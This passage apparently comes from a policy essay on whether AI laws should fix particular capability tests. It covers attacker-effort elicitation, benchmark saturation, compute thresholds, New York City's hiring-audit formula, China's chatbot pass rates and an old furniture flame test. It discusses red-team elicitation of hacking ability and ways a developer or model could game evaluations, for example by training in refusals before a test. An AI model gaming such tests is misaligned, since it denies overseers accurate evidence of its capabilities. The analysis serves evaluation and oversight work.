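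Defenders of open duties can reply that a law can require testers to match the effort of a realistic attacker, as the EU's code of practice does, without fixing the settings. Such a duty adapts as computing gets cheaper and tools improve, and it gives evaluators a reason to reject a test in which the developer made too little effort. But somebody still has to check whether the effort was sufficient, and the word "realistic" doesn't specify how much is enough.

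The check has to start with a description of the attacker. AISI's protocol covers attackers' knowledge, their resources, and how well they can apply elicitation techniques. Gekker and colleagues argue that testers should decide what level of an ability counts as dangerous before they see any results. It makes sense to set the attacker's resources in advance too, because a developer that has seen an alarming score has a reason to decide that the test assumed an attacker with too many resources.

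The three criminals have $20,000 and a month to spend. At $10 a run, they could pay for 2,000 attempts on the hospital. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, and the network never reacts to a failure, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. An evaluator who made only ten attempts would see no success 99 percent of the time.

Evaluators cannot always match an attacker's full effort, but they can check whether more effort still raises the score. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and showing that it has. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on a similar check. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the evaluator should report it as a lower bound. A score that has stopped rising is more reassuring, but it only shows that more of the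 same effort would not help, and a different scaffold still might.

Irregular's measure of cost per success helps to relate the curve to what an attacker can afford. It is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In the hospital example, each success costs $10,000 on average, which the criminals can afford and might expect to recover through a ransom. If it cost $10 million, they could not afford the same attack, though a state perhaps could.

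The evaluator also needs the full records of the test, because it cannot detect poor elicitation from a score alone. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate does not show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks. The records may show that the model misunderstood its instructions, refused to continue or lost its work to a software bug. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to record the settings they discarded as well as those they kept. With that record, an evaluator can see whether a developer stopped improving its prompts as soon as it had a convenient score.

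The most direct way to check whether the developer put enough effort into testing is to give a second team the attacker's budget and ask it to beat the developer's score. If the second team raises a Gatehouse result from 4 networks to 24 within that budget, the original effort was too small. If it fails to beat the score, that is weaker evidence that the effort was sufficient, since both teams may have missed the same method. METR's comparison with the commercial scaffolds was a check of this kind on its own work.

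Competent evaluators could still disagree about who counts as a realistic attacker. In January 2026, NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". An agency could reduce this uncertainty by approving a description of the attacker before the test. The description could state the attacker's budget in dollars instead of tokens, so that the amount of computing required for the test would rise as prices fell.

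The standard is hardest to apply to models that anyone can download. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a developer probably cannot imitate the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods might improve radically after release. It suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as conditions change. If a later test gives a worse result, a developer can restrict access to a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

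## How quickly do tests stop being informative, and how quickly can laws change?

The lock-in argument assumes that researchers will develop better tests sooner than legislators can amend the law. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that evaluation methods go out of date within months, but it gave no figures. Several prominent tests are now old enough to show how long they stayed informative, and we can roughly compare those periods with the dates of the frontier AI laws.

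### Two benchmarks that aged differently

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to it, and its organisers meant it to be the last broad academic benchmark with fixed answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set in early 2025, at 8.0 percent. By November 2026, the highest score listed on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* was 74.2 percent, by that model.

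The test conditions differed, though. Fable 5.2 had tools and ran at its highest effort setting, while the 2025 models reasoned from a standard prompt and gave an answer. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with web search, code execution and other aids, according to a web summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

The 2025 scores were also low partly because the organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. A new model with different weaknesses would have done somewhat better even if it had been no more capable overall. But neither point comes close to explaining a rise of 66 percentage points, and the organisers thought models could plausibly pass 50 percent by the end of 2025.

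The scores of the four models listed on Anthropic's page range from 57.2 to 74.2 percent, so after 22 months the exam can still separate a stronger model from a weaker one.

SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative sooner. OpenAI published this set of 500 programming tasks in August 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each candidate task. Eighteen months later it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

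At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In one, the scoring program rejected correct solutions unless they included a function whose name the task never mentioned. A model that failed all 82 could not score above about 84 percent, so the leading models were already close to the practical limit. OpenAI also found that every model it checked had seen some of the tasks in training.

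The scoring was faulty from the start, but this mattered little until models could solve most of the tasks that were scored properly. How long a test stays informative therefore depends partly on when somebody pays for an audit. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. They measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, with SE, the estimated random error in that gap:

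*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

The index *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SWE-bench Verified scores for five models, from 76.2 to 80.9 percent, which give an index of about 0.86. The four Humanity's Last Exam scores on Anthropic's later page give an index of about 0.04.

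However, the count of 29 depends heavily on how the error is calculated. To keep a few very large benchmarks from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, is therefore treated as having about 22. Using all 500 would lower its index from 0.86 to about 0.04. When they used the actual number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3 percent stayed in the same category, though the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

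Age has a weaker effect on benchmark saturation than the lock-in argument might suggest. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9 percent were highly saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than 60 months old, and the trend was not statistically significant. These figures cover a single point in time and probably leave out many tests that developers had already abandoned, because the selection favoured benchmarks still in use. Even so, benchmark lifetimes vary widely, with some highly saturated within two years and others still separating the best models after five.

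Larger benchmarks and those written by experts tended to hold up better. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), improving models usually master the easy questions first, which leaves fewer and fewer hard questions that can show which model is better. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, models passed the human score within 18 months.

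For a regulator, ruling out a danger is slightly different from ranking models. If five models each solved 2 of the 40 Gatehouse networks, the index would be 1, but the low scores could still reassure the regulator about all five. If they solved between 25 and 39, the test would rank them well but would not rule out the danger for any of them.

### When a test no longer rules out a danger

Anthropic's system cards record this second kind of failure. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its next capability thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". One was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had set benchmark scores in advance, and it could easily conclude that a model scoring below them had not reached the threshold.

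Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores three months later. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, relying mainly on general impressions of how it handled long tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools. Some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software around it, and in one automated test an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* confirms that the conclusion rested primarily on the survey, with most of the autonomy tests saturated.

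Hacking tests also stopped being informative. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench when one success in 30 attempts counted as solving a task, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress in this area. Cybench had been public since August 2024, so it stayed useful for about 18 months.

Later models made the problem worse. Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of the concrete tests, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its risk evaluations. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "much less clear" than for earlier models. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated.

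All of these examples come from one developer, and others may have harder tests. But Righetti describes the same problem with biology benchmarks.

The lock-in argument also depends on a better test being ready when the old one fails, and these cases show that one may not be. OpenAI could recommend SWE-bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had no comparable replacement for its tests of automated research, so it asked its staff. A law that named those tests would have required developers to run uninformative tests, but under an open duty, which names no tests, the judgment rested largely on the opinions of 16 Anthropic employees.

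### How long legislators have taken

The frontier AI laws give some idea of how quickly a legislature can act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois dates below and for the effective dates of the California and New York laws.

| Step | Dates | Months, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| California: veto of SB 1047 to signing of SB 53 | September 2024 to September 2025 | 12 |
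| California: signing of SB 53 to taking effect | September 2025 to January 2026 | 3 |
| New York: signing of the RAISE Act to its amendment | December 2025 to March 2026 | 3 |
| New York: signing of the RAISE Act to taking effect | December 2025 to January 2027 | 12 |
| Illinois: signing of SB 315 to the start of audits | July 2026 to January 2028 | 18 |
| EU: proposal of the AI Act to duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 | 51 |
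| EU: AI Act in force to the Commission's proposal to amend it | August 2024 to November 2025 | 15 |

None of the laws names a required test, so these steps are only a guide to how long replacing one would take. The closest comparison is New York's amendment. The legislature repealed and replaced the whole article in three months, which is far more work than changing the name of a benchmark. But Governor Hochul had stated her objections when she signed the original, so the two sides had a head start. A dispute over whether a test was still any good could last much longer.

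A small change would take less time than the EU's four years, which covered the making of an entire law, including a chapter on general-purpose models that negotiators added after the 2021 proposal. The timeline does show the danger of choosing a test early. A drafter in April 2021 might have picked MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions that was hard for models at the time. By early 2025, leading models were scoring above 90 percent on it.

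In Illinois, most of the delay comes after the vote. If SB 315 had named a new test that stayed useful for 18 months after the governor signed the bill, that period would have ended just as the audits began. The legislature could shorten the delay for a minor amendment, but developers would still need some time to prepare.

To change a regulation, a US federal agency normally publishes a proposal, collects public comments and then publishes a final rule. Even an uncontroversial change usually takes months, and a contested one can take years.

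### Five versions of a company policy

A company can rewrite its own rules much faster. The changelog in Anthropic's frontier AI framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, about four to six weeks apart.

The February version was a complete rewrite. Three of the four versions that followed changed how Anthropic describes a dangerous ability, though none of the four replaced a test. In April it clarified when AI would count as having dramatically accelerated AI research. It then revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and in July it revised the AI research threshold again, conceding that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The remaining changes mostly concerned who reviews and reads its risk reports. A legislature that wrote a capability threshold into law instead of a specific test might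 therefore also have to amend the law often.

Anthropic had already dropped prespecified tests from the policy in October 2024 and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. It also removed a rule that set aside 1 percent of a model's computing for elicitation, because specific methods could become outdated as research advanced.

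Anthropic's staff had by then already updated the autonomy test from the tasks specified in the old policy, as the company disclosed in a review of its first year under that policy. They had not changed the policy first, and its wording was ambiguous about whether they had to. This was lock-in on a very small scale, because the specified tasks had become outdated within about 13 months even though the company was free to rewrite the document. However, the tasks were only placeholders, and naming them did not stop the staff from using a test they considered better.

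Frequent revision also makes a commitment easier to abandon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that, on balance, a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow. A statute is harder to update than a company policy, which also means a developer cannot loosen it when it becomes inconvenient.

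### How often would a named test be out of date?

In a simple model, a test is informative for *L* months after publication. On the day it stops being informative, the legislature picks a replacement published that same day, which takes effect *A* months later. Until then, the law still requires the old test. Once the new test takes effect, it is informative for *L* − *A* months before the process starts again.

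One cycle lasts *L* months, so the law requires an expired test for a fraction *A*/*L* of the time. If *A* is at least *L*, every replacement has expired by the time it takes effect, and the law never requires an informative test.

| Useful life of a test (*L*) | Replacement takes 3 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | Always expired | Always expired |
| 18 months | 17% | 67% | Always expired |
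| 60 months | 5% | 20% | 30% |

A useful life of 18 months matches SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and SuperGLUE, but all three are known for having stopped being informative. Humanity's Last Exam has already lasted longer. If tests stay informative for 18 months, a legislature that always moved as fast as New York did in early 2026 would require an expired test about a sixth of the time. A legislature that took a year to change its law would do so about two-thirds of the time.

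Some of the model's assumptions favor legislators. It assumes that a good replacement is available on the day they need it, but Anthropic's experience suggests that there may be none. Legislators would probably also want to see a test in use before they required it. If the replacement were six months old when they chose it, and the amendment took 12 months, a test that stayed informative for 18 months would stop being informative on the day the amendment took effect.

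It also assumes that everybody notices at once when a test expires, but only an expensive audit revealed SWE-bench Verified's faults. If noticing takes three months, and the legislature then chooses the newest test and takes three more months to adopt it, the share of time with an expired test rises from 17 to 29 percent.

In other respects the model overstates the problem. Legislators could start amending the law before the old test expires. If an amendment takes 12 months and a test lasts 18, starting a year early closes the gap. But each new test would already be 12 months old when it took effect. The law would therefore have to change every six months, with two amendments under way at any time, and a legislature is unlikely to keep that up.

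A law could also name a benchmark whose maintainers regularly refresh the questions, which might extend *L* without an amendment. Akhtar and colleagues recommend such updates. New questions of the same difficulty would deal with leaks but would not help once models could answer that kind of question. The maintainers would then have to keep making the test harder, which would make scores from different years difficult to compare.

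A test that no longer distinguishes among leading models can still be useful as a minimum threshold. A law that used Cybench only to excuse weak models from further testing could keep it for years, even if leading models solve nearly all of it.

An out-of-date test could do much more harm if the law set a pass mark, and how quickly the legislature corrected it would probably depend on whom it harmed. If every new model solved 38 of the 40 Gatehouse networks, a ban on releasing models that solved 20 or more would block them all, and developers would immediately demand an amendment. If a fault in Gatehouse instead gave dangerous models low scores, developers would lose nothing, and the legislature might not hear of the fault until an attack exposed it.

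## What happened when AI rules did fix a measurement?

No frontier AI law names a dangerous-capability evaluation, so none has yet become outdated in a statute. But some AI rules contain a fixed number or procedure. The EU and several US states use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models their laws cover. New York City prescribes a formula for checking hiring software for bias, and China sets pass rates for chatbots. These rules are old enough to show some of what happens to a measurement once it has legal force, although only the computing power rules were written with frontier models in mind, and they determine who must test rather than how.

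### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Training a large language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^25, operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The US state laws start at 10^26, the figure in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

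Legislators chose training computation because models trained with more of it were generally more capable. A developer can also estimate the figure from its hardware plans before training begins, whereas any test, such as Gatehouse, needs a finished model. If a law instead covered "dangerous models", a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law required testing. The threshold also exempts university groups and small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it.

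The link between training computation and ability has since weakened. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Its base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Reinforcement learning, which then trained the model on problems by rewarding successful attempts, added comparatively little computation. R1 was therefore close to the frontier while using about a third of the computation set by the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of that set by the American one.

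Work done after training widens the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that it can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would. If so, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the upper end of that range is above the US threshold. Computation used while a model is running can also improve its performance, but it doesn't count towards the thresholds.

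Drafters have responded mainly by changing which computing counts. Like California's law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, includes computing for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The bill's definition doesn't mention computing that another model uses to generate training data, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count it. These changes keep the measure closer to how developers now train models, but they leave the threshold the same.

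### Who can move the threshold

The Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not. The 10^25 threshold is therefore a presumption, and officials can correct individual mistakes without changing the number.

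According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, and any change needs a vote of the legislature. Legislators also removed models below the computing threshold from the bill, so the law cannot cover a dangerous model trained with, for example, 9 × 10^25 operations.

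The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation.

One reason to raise the threshold is that, as hardware gets cheaper, more companies will cross 10^26 operations with models that are by then unremarkable. Congress may also not want an agency to extend its own reach. But the bill also tells the official to set the threshold at the level that best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, and those advances are a reason to lower it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations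 in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026. The official could recognise the problem in a review but would still have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

The same 10^26 threshold appears in the executive order of 2023 and the federal bill of July 2026, even though the way developers build models changed considerably in between. It is harder to tell whether the threshold has changed developers' behaviour. Reinforcement learning and longer runs made models better and often cheaper, so companies had strong commercial reasons to adopt them. A company that also wanted to stay below a legal threshold would have made the same choices, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

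An outdated threshold does less damage than an outdated test would. It can leave a dangerous model outside the law, but it doesn't certify that model as safe or lower the quality of testing for the models the law still covers.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, comes closer to the disputed case because it names a measurement and requires companies to publish the result. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, settled the details in two rounds of rulemaking, and the law took effect in July 2023.

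The agency's rules prescribe the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that a tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. If a tool screens 100 men and 100 women for a finance job and advances 50 men and 30 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under the four-fifths rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, however, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with it. The law is at the fourth of the five levels of legal detail.

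Now suppose the same tool screens 100 men and 100 women for a warehouse job and advances 30 men and 50 women. The ratio for men is 0.6. But the rules allow auditors to pool data from different jobs, and even from different employers. Across both jobs, the tool advanced 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined pymetrics, a vendor whose software screens applicants for many employers. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that the study covered 4 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,700 positions. About 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the software's selections breached the four-fifths rule against their group. These breaches were not visible in the vendor's aggregate figures. The researchers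 argue that analysing only pooled data is an improper, or at least incomplete, reading of federal guidance, which was written to judge one employer at a time.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) found a similar problem at a public employment agency in Barcelona. Women made up 51.5 percent of the people registered and 49.8 percent of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. But when the researchers examined each stage of the process, they found five disparities, including a ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs. New York's law doesn't apply in Barcelona, but the comparison suggests that an audit can apply the law's formula correctly and still miss disparities at individual stages, because analysts, employers and software all affect who gets hired.

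### Few audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If two companies used identical software but one gave its score less weight, only the other could need an audit. Outsiders therefore can't count the employers that fail to comply, which is the difficulty the study's title refers to.

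Employers also have a reason to withhold poor audit results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, and publishing a ratio of 0.6 might lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. The tools in published audits may therefore score better than those in general use.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier search had found that 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because a single low ratio places an audit in the 53 percent, and the 13 distinct reports in the earlier search contained about 30 ratios each (386 in total).

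The audits were often poor even by the law's own standard. An impact ratio can't exceed 1, because the most-selected group is the comparator, yet 54 percent of the audits reported at least one above 1. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparator. Some audits used invented test data, and in at least one of them a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent.

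The city did little to correct any of this. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When they called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency.

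The agency has since promised to improve, and enforcement may become much tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new division for research and data analysis, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

No one can say how much of the law's poor record is due to the impact ratio. The complaints line lost most complaints, and employers could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover them, so even a perfect formula would probably have failed. Some employers also stopped using AI hiring tools, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In a count of published audits, these employers look the same as those that ignored the law.

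There is some evidence that auditors did only what the formula required. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the race and sex categories in the law, leaving out others such as age and disability. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This fits the worry that a test named in law becomes a safe harbour in practice. But there is no comparable collection of audits from before 2023, and many of these companies might have published nothing without the law.

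The prescribed formula made the flaws easier to find. If the city had required only a "suitable assessment of bias", one employer might have published a ratio and another a consultant's letter. Because employers all had to report the same quantity, six researchers could combine 116 audits into one dataset and test how missing information might change the results. This still took them hundreds of hours because the city hadn't specified a file format or a central place to publish. The Comptroller's staff could also check 32 companies against specific requirements and show that the agency had missed problems.

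The formula has not changed. DLA Piper was still describing the same annual calculation in January 2026, after two studies and an official audit had exposed problems with the law. The agency that wrote the rules could allow less pooling without the city council amending the statute, but it hasn't, which suggests that putting the detail in an easily amended document doesn't ensure that anyone will amend it.

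### China's pass rates

China went further and set pass marks. In February 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that companies should follow when they register a public chatbot or similar service with the authorities. It covers 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content, such as subversion of state power, discrimination and breaches of copyright.

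The provider writes its own three banks of questions, one to test whether the service produces harmful content, one that the service should refuse, and one that it should answer. It then draws a sample from each and has to reach the set rates. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is based on this document and took effect in November 2025. The table compares the two documents.

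| Requirement | Technical document, February 2024 | National standard, in force November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harmful-content bank | 2,000 questions, recommended | 2,000, in an appendix "for reference" |
| Size of the two refusal banks | 500 questions each | 500 each, in the appendix |
| Updates to the question banks | At least monthly, recommended | At least monthly, in the appendix |
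| Acceptable answers on harmful content | At least 90% of 1,000 or more sampled questions | At least 90%, in the main text; sampling method in the appendix |
| Refusals where the service should refuse | At least 95% of 300 or more | At least 95%, in the appendix |
| Refusals where the service should answer | At most 5% of 300 or more | At most 5%, in the appendix |
| Media and languages the banks must cover | Not specified | All those the service supports |

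None of the numbers in the table changed in the 20 months between the two dates, but the drafters changed their legal weight. In 2024 the pass rates were requirements, though a provider could use a different method if it proved that the method was equally safe. The main text of the national standard keeps only the 90 percent rate. It now requires a service to refuse plainly extreme questions and answer all others, though an assessor who follows the appendix will still apply the old refusal rates. The drafters also loosened a rule on when to suspend users. The 2024 document specified three harmful inputs in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the provider choose the number and announce it.

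TC260 finished the technical document fairly quickly, within five months of circulating a first draft in October 2023. The national standard took about a year to go from its May 2024 draft to publication, and another six months to come into force, which is neither fast nor slow compared with the US state laws. The advantage was that providers were supposed to refresh the questions every month, which didn't require amending the rules.

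The design solves some problems that a simple Gatehouse rule would have. With a sample of 1,000, chance has little effect on the result. If a service's true rate of acceptable answers is 88 percent and its answers are independent, it will reach 90 percent in only about 3 runs out of 100. Using two refusal limits also makes the test harder to game. A company could easily pass the first by training its model to refuse anything about politics, but that model would fail the other because the third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. Legislators worried about developers training refusals into a model before a test could use a similar pair of limits.

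Letting providers write the questions gives them back much of the freedom that a pass mark is supposed to remove. A company with an easy bank and one with a hard bank can both report 92 percent, so their scores can't be used to tell which service is safer. An average can also hide a serious gap. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one kind of risk and the service gives an unacceptable answer to every one of them, it can still score 97.5 percent overall. That may be tolerable for some sorts of offensive content, but it would be a bad way to test whether a model helps people make weapons, because a few correct answers could be enough to do harm.

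The 2024 document did tell providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that might deceive people or replicate themselves, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no question bank or pass rate to any of them, and the requirements in the national standard no longer contain the clause. This may be because TC260 took up these risks in a separate AI safety governance framework in September 2024. The omission could also mean that practice narrowed to the risks with numerical requirements, but the first explanation is simpler.

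There is little evidence of what companies did. Geopolitechs' newsletter article on the draft, *What's in China's new national standard*, reports the committee's statement that companies had "widely practised" the 2024 document. The committee was judging its own work, but the claim is plausible because companies needed an assessment report to register their services, and Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business had helped to write the requirements. Their involvement also makes it hard to know whether the document changed how these companies tested or only recorded what they were already doing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in the introduction to its English translation of the standard that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

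## Have legally required tests become outdated in other fields?

The AI rules that require a specific measurement are only a few years old. Governments have required particular tests of furniture, medicines and cars for much longer, and in each of these fields a test stayed in force for years after people had good reason to doubt it. Bank supervisors and water regulators have found ways to keep their tests more current.

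### The furniture flame test

In 1972 California's legislature required all upholstered furniture sold in the state to be fire retardant, and left a state bureau to define "fire retardant". The bureau's Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), in force from 1975, required the foam inside a sofa to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers could meet this requirement however they liked, but the cheapest way was to add flame-retardant chemicals to the foam. According to *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?*, many manufacturers made everything they sold in the US to California's standard.

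The test had poor construct validity. The California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the bureau eventually replaced it, notes that in a real fire the cover fabric ignites first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame than the test used. In 1985 a federal study found no significant difference between untreated foam and foam treated to pass TB 117. Later federal research found that lightly treated foam could increase the damage from a smouldering cigarette, and smoking caused about 44 of the 50 deaths a year from furniture fires in California. Most foam was treated by then, so TB 117 may have prevented some deaths from open flames, but the 1985 result suggests that the treatment did little.

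The bureau replaced the test in 2013, 28 years after that study, and didn't need a new statute to do it. Governor Jerry Brown ordered a review in June 2012, and a year later the bureau had published TB 117-2013, which tests whether materials resist a smouldering cigarette. The bureau adapted the new test from a voluntary standard that had existed since the late 1990s and that 80 to 85 percent of US manufacturers already followed.

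Lobbying explains part of the delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Exposed* (2015) describes Citizens for Fire Safety, a supposedly grassroots group that three flame-retardant manufacturers set up in 2007. Its former head testified that the group had defeated 58 of 60 flame-retardant bills across the country in five years, and he estimated that it spent $22 million fighting a single California measure. A burn specialist told legislators about children who had died in preventable fires, but the Chicago Tribune later found that the stories were fabricated. The group was founded 22 years after the federal study, however, so it can't account for the first two decades of delay.

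Meanwhile, flame retardants spread into homes. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* puts the use of PentaBDE, the main flame retardant in furniture foam, at about 46,000 metric tons in the US and Canada between 1970 and 2004. House dust in California contained 7 to 10 times as much of PentaBDE's components as dust elsewhere in the two countries, according to *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children*. A briefing for California legislators, *Oversight Hearing on State Furniture Flammability Standards* (Wieckowski, 2012), cites research linking this family of chemicals to reduced fertility and lower IQ, although such associations don't show how much harm TB 117 caused. California banned PentaBDE but kept the test, so many manufacturers switched to chlorinated Tris, which companies had removed from children's sleepwear in the 1970s as a probable carcinogen.

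TB 117 did make the state's flammability rules enforceable. The bureau wrote that without a standard method it would have "no practical way" of enforcing them. It is less clear that the test saved lives. Furniture fires fell by 80 percent nationally, but smoke alarms, child-resistant lighters and self-extinguishing cigarettes could all have contributed.

The replacement then became harder to change than the original. In the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016), federal staff advised against adopting the standard nationally. They found that its small mock-ups did not adequately predict how real furniture burns, and that the standard foam and fabric varied from batch to batch. Congress adopted it anyway in December 2020. The Commission's *Standard for the Flammability of Upholstered Furniture* (2021) shows that the statute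 incorporates only the June 2013 edition, so the federal rule will stay the same if California improves the test. In *Regulatory Compliance*, the furniture manufacturers' association AHFA states that it drafted the provisions. Up to 95 percent of furniture on the market already complied.

Some experts also doubt that a cigarette test is enough. In *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test for Assessing Fire Blocking Performance*, Nazaré, Pitts and colleagues (2016) note that most losses occur once a fire is flaming, even if a cigarette started it. The chemical company Chemtura, which sued to bring back the old test, therefore had a reasonable point about open flames, though the old test addressed them poorly.

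### Animal tests in drug law

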